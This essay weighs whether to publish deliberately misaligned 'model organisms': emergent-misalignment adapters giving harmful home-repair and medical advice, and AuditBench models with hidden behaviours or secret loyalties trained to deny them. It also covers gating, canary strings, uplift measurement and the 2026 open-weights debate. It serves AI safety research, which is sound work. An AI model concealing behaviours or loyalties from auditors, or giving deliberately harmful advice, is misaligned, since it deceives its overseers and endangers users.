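People outside the large companies would struggle to make such a collection. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the conversations with a "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, which ordinary customers cannot use. Kane and Jiao are both at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Jiao is also at the University of Chicago. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025 when it released a Llama copy of an organism that four teams had investigated inside the company. It had found the original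 useful and thought the field would progress faster if more organisms were public.

The added risk can also be very small. cds-jb's *em-unsafe_diy-narrow* (an adapter for Qwen3-14B that uses Turner's recipe) gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of questions about home repairs, while the base model gave none. One answer recommends twisting bare wires together and wrapping them in tape, which could hurt someone who follows it but doesn't help an attacker. The base model was already public, and cds-jb trained the adapter with one pass through 6,000 examples, which a hobbyist could afford.

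### The case against release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded, and that people can remove any safeguards the weights still contain. For a model organism, this matters most when its makers have misjudged how it behaves. cds-jb trained one adapter to misbehave only on home repair, and a second without the penalty that kept the bad behaviour within that subject. The first gave misaligned answers to 0.3% of general questions and the second to 19.8%. A group that expected only bad wiring advice, and published a model like the second before testing it on other subjects, would discover the wider misalignment after people could already download the weights.

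A model trained to misbehave can also pass for an ordinary one. Sheshadri's investigator was told to look for a hidden behaviour but missed it in almost two-thirds of its runs with ordinary chat, and someone who downloads a chatbot isn't looking for one. However, the researchers told the models in each test that they were PRISM-4, and some behaviours may be weaker without that instruction.

Repository names can mislead people about what a model was trained to do. A visitor to the auditing-agents account could easily take `qwen_32b_transcripts_only_then_redteam_low_animal_welfare` for a model that knows about animal welfare. Two models are called Qwen-Coder-Insecure, and a researcher who downloads EleutherAI's by mistake may conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't exist.

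Hobbyists often merge public models by averaging their weights, and may choose them by test scores without reading their model cards. A model trained to misbehave that does well on standard tests could become part of a popular merge, and the merged model might keep some of the misbehaviour. There seem to be no reported cases involving these models, but few people would be able to notice one.

Publishing the training data can cause problems even if nobody downloads the model. AI companies automatically collect much of their training text from the web, and presumably don't want it to include thousands of examples of bad medical advice. AuditBench's data also describe the behaviours that investigators are supposed to discover. If a future AI system trains on those files, it may recognise PRISM-4 and recall the answers, and the benchmark would no longer measure its skill at auditing.

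The last worry is that a harmful fine-tune saves misusers work. Whether it does depends on what the researchers trained the model to do. Most misusers want a competent, obedient model, so they gain nothing from one that gives bad advice or flatters them. A model that readily helps with cyberattacks could save them a good deal of work, because its makers have already assembled the data and checked that the training worked.

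AuditBench's models with secret loyalties are a harder case, because someone could rename one and distribute it as an ordinary assistant. The researchers have already done the difficult part by training it not to admit its loyalty.

### Releasing less than everything

Publishing only an adapter takes researchers almost no extra effort, makes accidental use less likely, and keeps it easy to compare the modified model with the base model. But anyone can merge the adapter into the base model and upload the result without the warnings. If the developer withdraws the base model, the adapter also becomes useless to anyone who doesn't already have a copy of that model.

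A group could instead publish only the training data and let others train their own model organism. Others may fail to reproduce the behaviour, as EleutherAI found when training on similar data. This option may not be safer either, because data that produce a harmful model from Qwen today can be used on a better base model next year, whereas published weights do not become more capable.

The reverse arrangement is more attractive for many organisms. In *Emergent Misalignment Organisms*, cds-jb gates the four harmful datasets, which have 6,000 examples each, but makes the adapters public. Like Turner's, the gate is meant to deter scraping. It would do little to stop a determined misuser, because cds-jb's cards explain how to generate similar data, but it only has to stop automated scrapers.

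Gating the weights would give the makers some control over who gets the first copy, but somebody has to review the requests. If a doctoral student does this and then leaves, requests may go unanswered, which effectively withdraws the model. Strict checks on affiliation would also exclude independent researchers, some of whom do careful work.

In a staged release, the group widens access step by step. It might give the organism to a few auditors, then run it on its own servers for a larger group, and publish the weights only if neither stage reveals anything alarming. Server access would be enough for some research, as AuditBench's best tools need only the model's text and control over how that text begins, though many chat services don't allow that control. Kane's method needs fine-tuning access, but the researchers think existing commercial fine-tuning services could be adapted for it. Running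 a 70-billion-parameter model for outside users costs money every month, while Hugging Face normally stores the weights for free.

Researchers can also limit the danger by using a small base model, which has fewer capabilities to misuse. More people can afford to run a small model, too. However, it may not be able to hide a behaviour as a stronger model could, so a method that catches it may fail on the systems people are worried about. Sheshadri and colleagues partly avoided this choice by making the same organisms at two sizes.

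Another option is to start from a base model trained on filtered data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Such a model would be a sensible base for one trained to obey harmful requests, because it would know less that could help someone do harm. But other researchers mostly study Llama and Qwen, and may not care how a filtered model behaves.

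Warnings are the easiest measure. The card for cds-jb's adapter describes the model as "deliberately misaligned" and tells people not to deploy it or act on its advice. A model's name can also carry a warning to places where nobody reads the original card. Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-1-deberta-nli-reward* (2026) lists another researcher's model, labelled as MIT-licensed, which the company offers to customers. The name is awful, but it should deter anyone who reads all of it from using the model in a clinic. A name that describes the behaviour spoils a blind test, so a name like `organism-17-do-not-deploy` would be better there.

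Researchers can add a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, to each data file. AI developers can then search their training text for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it was probably trained on those files. Adding the string takes two minutes and is worthwhile, although the method depends on developers searching for it and fails if someone copies the examples without it.

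### The July 2026 argument over open weights

A similar dispute about ordinary models became political in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

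On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness is still good for safety, because many people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and because defenders need tools comparable to attackers'. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

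Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post, its chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks open weights can carry more risk than closed ones, because developers cannot easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and supports exempting less capable ones, such as those from universities. He rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that an attacker could use a model to make a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

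The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic objects to open weights because they compete with its business, but it also notes that Amodei has objected for years. Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Hugging Face distributes the models.

Amodei's position is compatible with Anthropic's own releases of misaligned models. He worries about capability, and an organism built on Llama 3.3 is roughly as capable as Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. The same reasoning would not apply to an organism built on Kimi K3. AuditBench also gives the letter's signatories some support, since outsiders have used open weights to develop and test ways of finding hidden behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for their claim about defenders, because nobody has yet shown that these methods protect anyone from an attack.

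A week after the letter, the AI company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which bases release decisions on whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Assessing safety means testing which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens without its guardrails. Readiness depends on defences, such as whether organisations can fix software flaws early and detect attacks in progress. The company proposes giving access in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, so it might later release a model that it withholds now.

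Thinking Machines applied this to its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests, had four outside organisations probe the model, and fine-tuned it to look for worst-case abilities. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, the company was judging its own product, and it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It acknowledges that this comparison alone isn't sufficient, and also considered whether the models made harmful abilities easier to use. The second check is important because, under the comparison alone, each release raises the level of risk that the next one can match.

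The first question is more useful if "safe" means that a model can't do harm beyond what people can already do with public models, because a model organism would always fail a test of good behaviour.

### Measuring the added risk

The two sides would disagree less if they knew the uplift, which is how much more a misuser can achieve with the organism than without it. The 28.7% from cds-jb measures how often the model gives bad advice, not uplift.

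A proper test would give the same harmful tasks to at least three models: the public base, the organism, and the most helpful unrestricted model that misusers can already download. Suppose their success rates were 30%, 42% and 41%. The organism would clearly improve on its base but add almost nothing to what was already available. If the unrestricted model scored 31% instead, the organism's makers would have a strong reason to withhold it. Wallace and colleagues made similar comparisons, but did not give the rival open models the same hostile training.

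Ruling out a small difference takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,500 independent attempts with each model. Software can run that many attempts at computer-security exercises, but a study with human volunteers will rarely be large enough. Most groups will therefore be able to say only that the uplift is probably below some limit, such as ten percentage points. That may be enough assurance to release a model that writes insecure code, but not one that knows about viruses.

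Most of the organisms that researchers have published so far, such as flattering chatbots, don't need an expensive trial with 1,500 attempts before release. The group can check that the organism is no more capable than its base model, test it on subjects outside its training, and publish the adapter with a clear warning. The burden of proof should be much heavier for an organism trained to be useful to attackers, particularly if its base model is strong. A group that can't afford the measurements for such an organism should keep its weights private or share them with a few vetted researchers.

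Evidence about misuse would also help, and some already exists. Emergent Misalignment showed 563 downloads for Betley's model in April 2025, but a download count doesn't show who the users were. Companies that run organisms for customers could check whether anyone is using them for something other than research and publish the totals without identifying individuals.

Kane and colleagues work at recognised institutions and would probably have passed any reasonable vetting, so their study is evidence that researchers need access to models trained to misbehave, but not that everybody does. The model cards from cds-jb are a better argument for leaving such models ungated. They name no university or company, so vetting might have excluded cds-jb, but they include a comparison with the base model, a matched control and a plain warning, none of which is on the card that Betley and colleagues published.
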